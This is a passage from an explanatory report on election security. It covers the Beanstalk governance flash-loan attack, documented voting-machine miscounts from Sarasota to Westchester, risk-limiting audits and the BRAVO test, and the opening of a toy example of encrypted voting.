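3. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk and immediately held more than two-thirds of the votes.
4. The attacker voted for the proposal and triggered the emergency procedure, which handed over the deposits.
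5. The attacker repaid the loans and kept almost $80 million. The project lost about $182 million.

Steps 2 to 5 took place in a single transaction, within seconds. The program correctly found that two-thirds of the votes supported the proposal. The threshold was meant to ensure that most of the people with money at stake in the project agreed, but the program measured who held votes at one instant, and the attacker had a stake only for that instant.

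Companies have long fixed a record date before each meeting, and only those who own shares on that date may vote. Many token organisations similarly count the tokens that each member held before voting opened. This stops people from voting with flash loans, which must be repaid within a single transaction, but it does not stop ordinary borrowing. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners borrowed around 8% of the shares in the property company British Land shortly before the record date and voted them against the company's management.

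A delay between the vote and its execution gives members time to notice a suspicious majority and withdraw their money. Beanstalk's emergency procedure included a one-day wait, but it came before the vote, so the money was gone by the time anyone could see how the attacker had voted.

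## How voting machines have miscounted, lost or refused votes

Voters who pass every check on eligibility and identity still depend on the equipment that records and counts their choices. Between the voter's decision and the published total, a vote goes through seven steps:

1. **Ballot definition.** Before the election, staff prepare a file that tells the machines which spot on the paper or screen belongs to which candidate.
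2. **Marking.** The voter fills in an oval or touches a screen.
3. **Reading.** A scanner turns the marks on paper into data. A direct-recording machine takes the vote straight from the screen, often with no paper at all.
4. **Storage.** The machine saves the vote in its memory.
5. **Transfer.** Staff carry or send each machine's results to a central office.
6. **Aggregation.** A computer adds the results together.
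7. **Publication.** An official announces the totals.

Machines have failed at the first six steps, and people have failed at all seven.

### A candidate with 164 votes

Northampton County, Pennsylvania, first used its new touchscreen machines on 5 November 2019. The voter chooses on the screen, and the machine prints the choices on a paper card, shows the card behind a window and stores it. That night the machines gave Abe Kassis, a Democrat running for county judge, 164 votes out of about 55,000 ballots, with none in some precincts.

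Nobody believed this result, so staff scanned the paper cards overnight on other equipment. By morning they had counted 26,142 votes for Kassis, about 1,000 more than for his Republican opponent. The manufacturer, ES&S, blamed human error in setting up the electronic ballot.

The county caught the mistake because the result was absurd. If the same fault had deleted only 5% of Kassis's votes, he would have lost by about 300, which would have looked normal.

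Four years later, when Pennsylvanians voted yes or no on whether to keep two appeal judges, Northampton's machines printed each answer against the wrong judge on the voter's paper card. If someone voted yes to one judge and no to the other, their card showed the two votes swapped. Voters found the error by reading their cards. The county said the machines had stored the votes correctly.

Voters can easily miss an error on a ballot that a machine prints for them. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard, Allison McDonald and colleagues ran a mock election with 241 people and changed one choice on every printed ballot. Only 40% of the participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. A printed card is therefore weaker evidence of what a voter wanted than an oval the voter filled in by hand. Common Cause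 New York and others sued over New York's approval of the ExpressVote XL, which prints such cards. They allege that the machine does not let voters verify or correct their votes before it counts them, according to Democracy Docket's *New York Touch Screen Voting Machines Challenge*.

### Eighteen thousand blanks in Sarasota

In November 2006 the Republican Vern Buchanan beat the Democrat Christine Jennings by 369 votes for a congressional seat in Florida. In Sarasota County, Jennings's stronghold, touchscreen machines recorded about 18,000 ballots with no vote in that race. About one in seven touchscreen voters had apparently skipped the race, compared with about one in forty people who voted by post on paper.

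The two main explanations were that voters overlooked the race, which shared a screen with the much longer list of candidates for governor, and that the machines failed to register their touches. Laurin Frisina, Michael Herron and colleagues (2008), in *Ballot Formats, Touchscreens, and Undervotes*, made a strong case that the layout was the cause. In two other Florida counties, where the race for attorney general had a similar position on the screen, unusually many voters skipped that race too. State reviewers who read the machines' source code, and federal investigators who tested the machines, found no fault that could account for the blanks.

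At the postal voters' rate, about 3,000 people would have left the race blank, so some 15,000 votes were probably missing. Jennings took about 53% of the county's recorded vote. If the missing votes had split the same way, she would have made a net gain of roughly 800 to 900 votes, more than twice Buchanan's margin.

The machines kept no paper records, so nobody could examine the 18,000 ballots. Paper would have settled whether the machines were dropping votes, though it could not have recovered the choice of a voter who never noticed the race. Buchanan kept the seat, and Florida replaced most of its touchscreens with paper ballots.

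### Westchester's rejected ballots

On 3 November 2026, the scanners in all but one municipality of Westchester County, north of New York City, rejected paper ballots from the start of voting. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman defending one of the county's seats, wrote that an elections commissioner had phoned him about the problem at 6:02 a.m.

The explanation for the ballot scanner failures in Westchester County, New York, changed during the day. *NY’s Westchester County Removes, Then Changes, Reason for Ballot Box Failure* (Bannister, 2026) quotes a local television editor who reported in the morning that the county elections board was blaming ballots that were too thick. The board took that explanation down and later gave another. *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County* (O'Bier, 2026) reported a problem with the barcode on the ballots. By evening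 the state elections board had said that the scanners lacked a programming update they needed to recognise the ballots, and that staff had installed the update in only one municipality (Yi and Campbell, 2026, *Voting machine snafu may delay results in NY House race*). Two days later, News 12's *Vote counting continues in Westchester after widespread machine problems* (2026) still described conflicting reports about whether the programming or the pre-printed ballots were to blame.

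Except for the thick paper, these accounts may all describe the same fault. A scanner identifies the version of a ballot from codes printed on it. If the codes don't match the scanner's programming, one official can fairly blame the ballots and another the scanners.

The voters put their ballots into orange bags, which police guarded. Lawler's race against the Democrat Cait Conley could have decided which party controlled the House of Representatives, and both campaigns asked a court for a joint order on how to count the bagged ballots. According to *Westchester ballot counting takes place in Arsdley* (Katz, 2026), counting started at 11 a.m. the next day. Teams from both parties scanned 15,467 ballots that day and 63,980 on Thursday, 79,447 in all. On Thursday, one county legislator said more than 12,000 votes in his race were still uncounted. Conley was already giving interviews as the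 winner. Staff finished scanning the bagged ballots by 10 November.

Raw Story's *GOP commissioner quashes rumors he went MIA amid voting chaos* (2026) reported that Katie Miller, whose husband is a senior White House official, had posted that "this is how the Left steals elections". A rumour that the county's Republican elections commissioner had not come to work was also false, according to him and Lawler.

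It remains unclear why testing before the election did not catch the fault. New York law requires each county to test its scanners before an election, and a notice from the Westchester County Board of Elections (2023) invited candidates to watch. Staff run marked ballots through a scanner and compare its totals with the known result. A scanner that rejects every ballot should fail this test, so staff probably tested a different combination of ballots and programming from the one they sent to the polling places, or did not test all of the scanners. On election day the county executive, Ken Jenkins, promised a review. On 10 November he was still planning the two-party panel that would carry it out, according to *Jenkins plans to move ahead with panel reviewing what happened* (Katz, 2026). The state board's statement is the closest thing to an official finding.

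### Carteret's full memory

Carteret County, North Carolina, used direct-recording machines for early voting in 2004. The manufacturer had told the county that the memory could hold 10,500 ballots, but the machine was set to hold only 3,005. After reaching that limit, it kept letting people vote without storing their votes, and the county permanently lost 4,438 votes.

In the statewide race for agriculture commissioner, the Republican Steve Troxler led the Democrat Britt Cobb by 2,287 votes, so the lost votes could have changed the winner. Officials knew who had voted early but not which candidates they had chosen. The state elections board tried to order a new vote, which led to months of litigation.

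Troxler's campaign ended the dispute by asking the voters whose ballots were lost to swear to how they had voted. Once 1,076 had sworn that they chose Troxler, Cobb could not have won even with all of the other 3,362 lost votes. The campaign collected more than 1,076 such statements, and Cobb conceded in February 2005. These voters had to give up the secrecy of their ballots to make their votes matter, and the lost votes in the other contests were never recovered this way. North Carolina passed a law that year requiring paper records.

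### Wrong totals in Antrim, Schaerbeek and Waukesha

Antrim County, Michigan, is reliably Republican. Early on 4 November 2020, its website showed Joe Biden beating Donald Trump by 7,769 votes to 4,509. Trump had actually won by about 9,750 votes to 5,960.

*The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident* (2021), by J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist whom the state asked to investigate, traces the error to mismatched ballot definitions. In October, staff had corrected the ballots for a few townships, which changed the ballot definition. The central computer used the new version, but staff updated only some of the scanners. When the computer loaded results from scanners that still had the old version, it put the numbers in the wrong rows, so one candidate's votes appeared beside another's name. The scanners had counted correctly. Each had printed its totals on a paper strip when the polls closed,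 and staff fixed most of the errors by typing in the figures from the strips.

A private firm working with Trump's supporters nevertheless claimed that the machines had been designed to produce errors. In December, officials counted every presidential ballot in the county by hand, in public, and Trump's margin grew by 12 votes.

In the Brussels municipality of Schaerbeek on 18 May 2003, voters made their choices on a computer, which wrote them to a magnetic card. Each voter then dropped the card into an electronic ballot box. One candidate from a tiny party was credited with more personal votes than were possible given the votes for her party's list. When officials ran the cards through the machines again, every total was the same except hers, which was 4,096 lower.

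The size of the error suggests its cause. Computers store numbers as rows of ones and zeros, and the thirteenth digit from the right is worth 4,096, so the total rises by exactly that amount if the digit flips from zero to one. The experts appointed to monitor the election analysed the program's source code in detail for their report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003). They found no bug and concluded that a digit had probably flipped by itself. Popular accounts often blame a cosmic ray, which can flip a digit in a memory chip, but nobody could test that afterwards.

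The magnetic cards were a good check on the addition, because the computer that added up the votes could not alter them, but voters could not read the cards to check that their votes had been recorded correctly. Belgium's later machines print a ballot with the vote in readable form as well as a barcode, according to CPCP (2019), a Belgian civic education centre. The voting machines that French towns adopted had a similar weakness. At a 2018 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, members heard that the national cybersecurity agency wanted to replace them with models that would allow a recount.

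Errors at the last step are usually human. In April 2011 JoAnne Kloppenburg claimed victory in a Wisconsin supreme court election, with a 204-vote lead in the unofficial results. The next day the clerk of Waukesha County announced that her figures had left out all 14,315 votes from the city of Brookfield, because she had failed to save them in a spreadsheet. The other candidate, David Prosser, won by about 7,000 votes. Brookfield's machines had worked, and the city had published its own totals on election night.

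### What survived each failure

| Case | Votes affected | What was left to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northampton, 2019 | about 26,000 | Printed cards | Corrected overnight |
| Sarasota, 2006 | about 18,000 blanks | Nothing on paper | Never settled |
| Westchester, 2026 | more than 79,447 | Ballots marked by hand | Scanned within a week |
| Carteret, 2004 | 4,438 | List of voters only | Votes lost for good |
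| Antrim, 2020 | about 7,000 swing in the margin | Ballots and printed strips | Corrected and counted by hand |
| Schaerbeek, 2003 | 4,096 | Magnetic cards | Corrected by rereading |
| Waukesha, 2011 | 14,315 | Ballots and city totals | Corrected in two days |

Whether officials could repair a failure hardly depended on its size. Westchester's scanners failed to read at least eighteen times as many ballots as Carteret lost, but all of the unread ballots still existed the next morning.

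The list is also biased because it includes only errors that someone noticed. Most were obvious, such as a candidate with almost no votes, a Republican county won by a Democrat, or a candidate with more votes than her own party. A modest error in a plausible direction would not stand out in this way. To find one, officials would have to compare the paper records with the machine totals even when nothing looks wrong, as they do in a risk-limiting audit.

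Outsiders cannot always force a recount. In Rockland County, New York, a group sued for a hand recount of the 2024 results. A judge dismissed the case in December 2025, partly because the group lacked standing, the legal right to bring it (Caruso, 2025).

### How accurately people count

Counting ballots by hand instead of by machine also produces errors. In *Post-Election Auditing*, Stephen Goggin, Michael Byrne and Juan Gilbert (2012) had small teams count ballots. In some teams, one member read each vote aloud while others marked a tally. The rest sorted the ballots into piles by candidate and counted each pile. Sorting was less accurate, and error rates reached about 2%.

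Working election staff may do better. In 2023 staff in Mohave County, Arizona, hand-counted 850 test ballots with 36 contests each and made 46 errors in 30,600 readings, or 0.15%. The count took three days, and at that pace the same team would have needed about 350 working days, or roughly 16 months, to count 100,000 ballots. The US federal guidelines of 2005 allowed a voting system no more than one error in 500,000 ballot positions during testing, but a laboratory test does not cover mistakes staff make when setting up an election.

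Actual recounts are a fairer comparison because they include those mistakes. Stephen Ansolabehere, Barry Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Recounts*, studied two statewide recounts in Wisconsin, including the one that followed the Waukesha mistake. The recounts changed a few votes in every thousand, and totals generally changed less where ballots had first been counted by scanner than where they had first been counted by hand.

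Average error rates don't show whether errors cancel out or add up, though. Suppose that people count 10,000 ballots by hand and misread 1% of them, with errors equally likely to favour either candidate. Most of the 100 errors cancel out, and the margin is typically wrong by about 20 votes or fewer. In Antrim, one outdated file moved the margin by about 7,000 votes among some 16,000 voters, because it affected every ballot from a given scanner in the same way. Machines are usually more accurate than people, but when they fail they can be much further off. Scanning every ballot and then checking some of the paper by hand combines the strengths of both, because a tired counter and a misconfigured scanner are unlikely to make the same mistake.

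### Complaints without a malfunction

Trust in the machines can fall even when they work. During early voting in October 2026, voters in Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas posted that touchscreens had selected the wrong candidate. Most of the complaints came from Democrats, and some voters saw them as evidence that the machines were rigged to favour Republicans. Stella Parton, a sister of the singer Dolly Parton, wrote that she had to correct her vote three times near Nashville because the machine kept choosing the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

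In ABC News' *Why reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026), election officials told the Associated Press that when a touchscreen selects the wrong name, the cause is almost always user error or a screen that needs recalibrating. They also said complaints were no more common than in past years. Tennessee's elections coordinator described the reports there as unintended touches. One county administrator in Texas said that "100% of the time" the voter had tapped the wrong part of the box or had tapped hard enough to put the screen out of alignment. That is a little too confident, because a misaligned screen is a real malfunction even if a voter caused it accidentally. But these voters saw the wrong name light up, corrected it and cast the vote they wanted, as the review screen is meant to allow. Rigging would be harder to notice if the machine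 showed the right name and recorded the wrong one.

Nissenbaum (2026), in *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*, noted that voters from both parties have complained of switched votes, citing Mississippi in 2019 and Georgia and Illinois in 2024. Voters' trust seems to depend less on how the equipment performs than on who is in power. After 2020, most of those who doubted the count were Republicans. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC before the 2026 midterms, many Democrats said they had lost trust in election results over the previous four years, and many named interference by the president as a major concern.

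Before the vote, Bob Spindell, a Republican member of Wisconsin's elections commission who had signed false certificates for Trump in 2020, offered to bet $100 that something would go wrong in Milwaukee (Shur, 2026, *As Milwaukee struggles to run a smooth election*). He would have won. Officials found a counting machine with no security seal on one of its panels, before it had counted any ballots, and two workers had forgotten to write down identifying numbers. Republican critics stopped watching the count once it was clear that their side had lost. Any city with that many machines and workers will make some mistake on election day, so Spindell was nearly certain to win the bet whether or not anyone was cheating.

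## Auditing a count without trusting the software

An election office can catch a miscount that produces a plausible total by checking the result against evidence that the software could not have altered, usually paper ballots. This is easier than proving that the counting software is correct, which is extremely hard for a large program and would also require proving that every machine ran the approved version all day.

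### Software independence

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST defined the property that makes such a check possible. A voting system has *software independence* if an unnoticed fault or alteration in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots has this property because a recount of the paper would reveal its mistakes, but a paperless touchscreen lacks it because its software writes the only record.

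Rivest and Wack also defined a strong form, in which officials must be able to correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. The difference mattered in Carteret County, where the list of voters revealed that votes were missing but officials could not use it to restore them.

The voluntary federal guidelines for US voting machines adopted the principle of software independence in February 2021 and extended it to hardware. The principle is only a starting point, because a software-independent system can leave traces of an error that nobody looks for, that cost too much to find, or that are lost because staff stored the ballots badly, as *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) points out. The statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner therefore proposed *evidence-based elections*, in which officials must publish convincing evidence that they found the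 right winner or admit that they cannot.

### Which audits count

The meaning of "undetectable" depends on which checks officials may carry out. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines software independence relative to a stated set of audits, each of which takes the evidence from an election and either accepts or rejects the result. The set includes only audits that are legal and affordable, so the same machines and ballots can be software-independent in a state that allows a hand count but not in one that forbids it.

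They also found two loopholes in the original wording. It sets no penalty for false alarms, so an audit that rejected every result would satisfy it. It also requires only that a change be detectable in principle, so an almost useless audit would satisfy it too. For example, if the software altered 2% of the scans and officials compared one randomly chosen ballot with its scan, they would have a 2% chance of noticing.

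Jamroga and colleagues closed both loopholes by measuring an audit by ε, the largest chance that it rejects a correct outcome, and δ, the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. They assume an attacker who knows the audit plan but not which ballots the auditors will draw. Tossing a coin to accept or reject the result makes ε + δ equal 1, so a useful audit has to get the sum below 1. An accurate recount of well-kept paper ballots brings both numbers to zero, but it is expensive.

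### How a risk-limiting audit works

A *risk-limiting audit* is a check of randomly drawn paper ballots that has a set minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported outcome. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that it will fail to do so. The outcome here means who won, since exact totals are almost impossible to get right. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explained the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*:

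1. Officials confirm that the paper ballots are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. This is a *compliance audit*.
2. They write a manifest, a list of every box and the number of ballots in it. If three boxes hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot number 254 is the 24th in the second box.
3. They generate a random number in public. Pennsylvania officials rolled ten-sided dice to get a 20-digit number in 2022.
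4. A published formula turns that number into a list of ballots to draw. Anyone can run the formula and check the list.
5. Staff fetch the ballots, read them by eye and calculate how strongly they support the reported winner.
6. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. If not, staff draw more ballots, and may end up counting all of them. A full hand count replaces the machine result.

An audit of this kind changes the outcome only after a full hand count, so ε is zero as long as people count accurately. A correct result may still trigger an unnecessary hand count. The risk limit is δ.

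The risk limit is the maximum chance that a wrong winner survives the audit. People often mistake it for the chance that the certified winner is wrong. If machines name the wrong winner in one election out of 1,000, a wrong winner would survive an audit with a 5% risk limit in at most one election out of 20,000.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) gives a trivial example of a risk-limiting audit, in which officials count every ballot by hand with 95% probability and otherwise do nothing. This audit has a risk limit of 5% but saves hardly any work. Better methods keep the same limit and stop early when the result is right.

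### The BRAVO test

The most widely tried method is *BRAVO*, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. Auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. For each sampled ballot, they multiply the score by twice the reported vote share of the candidate marked on it. They stop when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

Suppose candidate A reportedly beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. A ballot for A multiplies the score by 1.10, and a ballot for B multiplies it by 0.90. After ten ballots, seven of them for A, the score is about 1.42. After 600 ballots that split 330 to 270, exactly as reported, the score is 20.2 and the audit stops. If every ballot were for A, the audit would stop after 32.

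With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate score for the winner against each loser. They base each score's multipliers on the votes those two candidates received between them, and ballots for anyone else leave that score unchanged. In a worked example in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), three candidates have 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote. The audit checks at least 14 ballots, and 123 on average.

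### Why a wrong winner rarely passes

The score changes like a gambler's money. In the 55–45 example, the gambler starts with one dollar and, before each draw, bets a tenth of their current money at even odds that the next ballot will be for A. A win multiplies the money by 1.10 and a loss multiplies it by 0.90.

If A and B had actually tied, each draw would be equally likely to go either way and the two multipliers would average 1, so the gambler's expected money would stay at one dollar however long the game lasted. If B had won, the gambler would lose money on average.

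Let *q* be the chance that the money ever reaches $20 when A did not win. A gambler who quits at that point has at least $20 with probability *q* and at least $0 otherwise, so the average is at least 20*q* dollars. The average cannot exceed one dollar, so *q* is at most 1/20, or 5%. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, which *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) uses in a short proof that BRAVO keeps to its risk limit.

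The proof uses only the paper ballots and the random draw, so it holds whether a bug, a hacker or a clerk's mistake caused the wrong total. Auditors may also check the score after every ballot. This would invalidate an ordinary statistical test, because each extra check adds another chance of a misleading result.

### How many ballots it takes

When the reported shares are right, BRAVO needs roughly 2 × ln(20) / *m*² ballots on average at a 5% risk limit, where *m* is the margin as a fraction of the vote. Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed. The last column of this table shows a more efficient method, which compares each sampled ballot with its machine record.

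| Reported result | Average ballots with BRAVO | Ballots if compared with machine records |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 150 | about 31 |
| 55–45 | about 608 | about 62 |
| 52–48 | about 3,800 | about 155 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | about 620 |

The number of ballots an audit must sample depends much more on the margin than on the size of the electorate. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of 13.7 million ballots, and Lindeman and Stark calculated that a sample of about 97 ballots would have confirmed his win at a 10% risk limit. But a county with 100,000 voters and a one-point margin would need such a large sample that it might as well count every ballot.

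These are averages, and an unlucky sample can take much longer. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests drawing two to four times the average number of ballots for a roughly 90% chance of finishing in one round. Officials prefer large draws anyway. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) explains that each new round means coordinating several offices again and unsealing more boxes, so the method that samples the fewest ballots does not always take the least work.

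BRAVO also performs badly when the reported winner won by a smaller margin than reported. If A reportedly got 55% and actually got 52%, the gambler bets too much on A, so the score tends to shrink, and close to half of such audits would end in a full hand count that confirmed A's win. Stark's ALPHA method re-estimates A's share before each draw, using the ballots already seen, and adjusts the bet. In some of his examples, it needs about 100,000 times fewer ballots than BRAVO.

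### Comparing ballots with their machine records

Some scanners store a *cast vote record*, which lists how the machine read each ballot. Auditors can then draw a sample of ballots and check whether each one's record is right, instead of using the sample to estimate how everyone voted.

In the 50.5–49.5 race, B can have tied or won only if the records overstate A's lead by at least one point. At a minimum, one record in 200 would have to show a vote for A where the paper shows B. If that many records were wrong, the chance that 600 randomly drawn ballots would all match their records would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 600 matches give nearly as much assurance as a sample of 60,000 ballots without records. The figure in the table is slightly higher because Lindeman and Stark's rule allows for a few harmless mismatches.

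Mismatches between paper ballots and the scanner's records make the audit longer when they favour the reported winner. With a 10-point margin and a 10% risk limit, auditors must check 14 more ballots if a record shows no vote where the paper shows one for the loser. They must check 70 more if a record gives the loser's vote to the winner, because a properly working scanner should almost never make that error.

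To match a software record to its paper ballot, auditors need a serial number or a reliable storage order, and in 2012 no federally certified system reported records that could be matched this way. Merced County, California, made its own records for its November 2011 election. Staff made digital images of all 7,120 ballots, and Kai Wang, a PhD student, wrote a program to read them. It found the same winners as the official system. Four people each supplied two digits of a random number used to select 198 ballots, which auditors compared with Wang's records. All of them matched, which confirmed the mayor's 194-vote victory. The audit didn't require trusting either program, because if both had been wrong about the winner, auditors would probably have found ballots that didn't match Wang's records.

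The method depends on knowing how many errors would change the winner, which can be hard to work out. Australians rank candidates for the Senate, and officials eliminate the weakest one by one and pass their votes on. In Victoria in 2013, Ricky Muir appeared to have beaten Helen Kroger by 51,758 votes at the last stage. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (Chilingirian, Perumal and colleagues, 2016) found that changing only 2,595 ballots would have given Kroger the seat, because a different minor candidate would have been eliminated at an earlier stage.

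### When the paper itself is wrong

A risk-limiting audit checks the winner reported by the machines against the paper ballots. If somebody replaces a box of ballots beforehand, even a perfectly conducted audit can confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warned that without good evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater".

The compliance audit has to supply evidence that the ballots are complete and have not been tampered with. Staff can compare the seal on each box with a photograph taken at the polling place, read the box's custody log, and check the number of ballots against the signatures in the poll book. An election can fail this audit merely because its records are inadequate. Benaloh and colleagues think officials should declare no winner in an election that fails and should run it again.

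This rule seems too drastic when the doubt concerns one box. Auditors could instead assume that every ballot in that box was a vote for the loser and see whether the winner is still ahead. But the concern behind the rule is reasonable. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues concluded after the 2016 presidential election that no state had adequate laws for protecting its paper ballots and proving that they had been protected. Many states with paper records also made it hard for anyone, even a well-funded candidate, to have them checked.

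### The dispute over ballot-marking devices

A ballot-marking device prints a paper ballot from the voter's touchscreen choices, much as Northampton's machines did, and a scanner then counts it. If the device prints the wrong name and the voter does not notice, the error is already on the paper when the scanner counts it.

In a 2020 mock election, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues altered one choice on every printout, and 6.6% of participants told a poll worker. Suppose software switched 1% of 100,000 votes from A to B, which moves the margin by two points. At that rate, 66 of the 1,000 affected voters would complain. Officials would probably blame user error, as they did with the touchscreen complaints of October 2026, and none of the 66 could prove which name they had touched. If the switch made B the winner, a risk-limiting audit would confirm B, because the paper would also show B ahead.

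Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark argue from such evidence that these devices cannot guarantee that a result reflects what voters wanted. In *ALPHA*, Stark does not accept machine-marked ballots as a trustworthy record and would limit risk-limiting audits to ballots that voters marked by hand.

Rivest, who helped to define software independence, viewed ballot-marking devices more favorably. In *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (2018), he called such a device "just a 'fancy pencil'" that may be easier to use, especially for voters with disabilities. It also makes clean marks, whereas officials can disagree about what a voter meant on a hand-marked ballot. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Al Franken beat Norm Coleman in a recount largely because people read some ballots differently from the machines. Rivest assumed that every voter would have a chance to check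 and correct the printout, but conceded that some would barely look.

The two sides differ mainly over whether voters' checks of their own ballots can count as one of the audits in the formal definition. The mock election suggests that voters cannot be relied on to check unprompted. Signs asking them to check made little difference, but a spoken reminder after the ballot printed helped, particularly when voters carried a written list of their choices.

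On this evidence, hand-marked ballots are the safer default for people who can mark them. Federal law still requires accessible equipment at each polling place, but a faulty device could affect only the few ballots it printed. However, voters with disabilities would have weaker evidence of their votes, and if only two people at a polling place used the device, their printed ballots would be easy to pick out.

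### How American states audit

Colorado authorised trials of risk-limiting audits in 2009 and held the first in Arapahoe County in 2013. In 2017 it became the first state to audit a statewide election this way, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. Only some counties had equipment that could produce a record for each ballot, so statisticians devised a way to combine comparison audits in some counties with ballot polling in others. Rhode Island passed a law in 2017 that allowed risk-limiting audits from 2018 (Verified Voting's *audit laws*). After its 2021 election, it tried Broadrick and colleagues' method, which lets officials decide the size of each round after seeing the previous ones.

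MIT Election Lab counted seven states that required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026 and 36 that required traditional ones, in which staff check a fixed share of precincts, machines or ballots. Ohio, Oregon and Washington require a traditional audit but let officials choose a risk-limiting one instead. Mississippi requires only a check of procedures, such as whether staff signed the forms and sealed the ballots. Nebraska holds audits although it has no audit law. Louisiana still uses touchscreens that leave no paper, so a hand count could not correct their totals.

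*Everything you need to know about post-election audits* (Walker, 2026), a Votebeat article, describes two traditional audit rules. Alaska checks one precinct in each House district, and if the count is off by 1% or more, staff count that whole precinct by hand. Montana checks a tenth of a county's precincts, or at least two. If it finds any discrepancy, it checks three more precincts, and the machine must be examined before it is used again.

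Rules like these catch widespread faults well but often miss local ones. Suppose an outdated file has spoiled the count in five of a county's 100 precincts. A random check of ten precincts has only about a 42% chance of including any of the five, and five precincts can easily decide a close race. In a landslide, the same check is larger than necessary. New Mexico and Oregon therefore check more ballots when the margin is small.

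Most states audit before they certify, but according to Walker ten audit afterwards and nine have no rule. An audit that ends after certification may show that the wrong person is about to take office but give officials no way to stop it. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that there is no national standard.

Luke Belant of the National Conference of State Legislatures told Walker that, as far as he knew, audits essentially never change an outcome. This could mean that the machines are very reliable, that many audits are too weak to overturn a result, or both. But in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, badly configured scanners produced the wrong winners in two contests in a June 2006 primary, and a hand recount corrected the results.

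### Can the public follow the statistics?

Critics can fairly object that a risk-limiting audit requires people to trust statisticians instead of programmers, because most voters will never read the proofs behind it, such as the proof of Ville's inequality.

Observers don't need to take the audit on trust, because the procedure is simple enough to watch and repeat. Lindeman and Stark chose examples that an observer can work out with a pencil. Anyone who doubts that 20 is the right threshold for a 5% limit can toss a coin, multiply the score by 1.10 for heads and 0.90 for tails, and see how rarely it reaches 20. Ben Adida, whose company VotingWorks makes audit software, compared the method with an exit poll. Sampling ballots is more reliable than polling voters, who can refuse to answer or lie.

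Watching the whole audit is harder. Benaloh and colleagues argued that one person should be able to see enough of an audit to be convinced, which is impossible if ten teams work in separate offices for four days. One person can watch a county audit that draws only a few hundred individual ballots, but an observer of a statewide audit still has to rely on friends in other counties.

Publishing every machine record would let anyone add up the votes, but it would also threaten the secret ballot. A ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of choices. Someone buying votes could tell each seller to mark an unusual combination and then look for it in the published records. Benaloh and colleagues suggested publishing the records separately for each contest, so that they don't show the combination of choices on any ballot.

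Early samples can also mislead the public. If A won by 55% to 45%, a random sample of 100 ballots will show B ahead about 13% of the time, and a sample of 600 will do so less than 1% of the time. Publishing a small first sample therefore risks giving A's opponents a false reason to claim that B won, which is partly why Broadrick and colleagues recommend larger rounds.

### Eligibility and identity

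Jamroga and colleagues exclude registration databases and electronic poll books from the software their definition covers, and they assume that officials have correctly decided who may vote. An audit therefore counts a ballot from an impostor or an ineligible voter as valid. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of signatures can reveal a stuffed ballot box but cannot reveal an impostor who signed the poll book.

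In North Carolina's Ninth District, a risk-limiting audit would very probably have confirmed the Republican's lead, because the tainted mail ballots existed on paper. Investigators found the fraud by looking at who had requested, witnessed and collected them.

An audit also cannot detect votes that officials wrongly kept out. If staff reject a genuine voter's envelope, or a database match removes the voter from the roll, no ballot enters the pile that auditors draw from, so even a full hand count will match a total that lacks that vote. Some places check a little of this separately. Florida counties, for example, may compare the list of people recorded as having voted with the number of ballots. Estimating how many eligible people lost their votes, including those removed from the roll in West Bengal, would take a separate random sample of rejected envelopes and cancelled registrations.

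## Counting encrypted votes and keeping the keys

A risk-limiting audit needs paper ballots, and a citizen who votes over the internet from abroad leaves none. Cryptographers have designed another form of evidence for such votes. *End-to-end verifiability* lets voters check that the system recorded their own encrypted vote, and lets anyone check that it tallied the recorded votes correctly. Such a system is software-independent, because the checks would expose a faulty program. But reading the result requires a secret key, which the people who keep it can lose.

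### A vote among three people

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo vote on a proposal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They want to know the total without revealing anyone's choice. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so 24 becomes 1 and 128 becomes 13.

All arithmetic in this example keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The organisers choose a secret key, 7, and publish 2⁷ = 128, which becomes 13, as the public key. Each voter's device picks a random number *r* and posts two numbers on a public list. The first is 2 to the power *r*, and the second is 13 to the power *r*, doubled if the vote is yes.

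| Voter | Vote | Random number | Entry on the public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 | 8, 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 9, 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 4, 16 |

Ada and Cleo both voted yes, but their entries look unrelated because their random numbers differ. Anyone can multiply the entries together. The product of the first numbers is 8 × 9 × 4 = 288, which becomes 12, and the product of the second numbers is 1 × 4 × 16 = 64, which becomes 18. The pair (12, 18) encrypts the total, because each yes vote put one factor of 2 into the second number.

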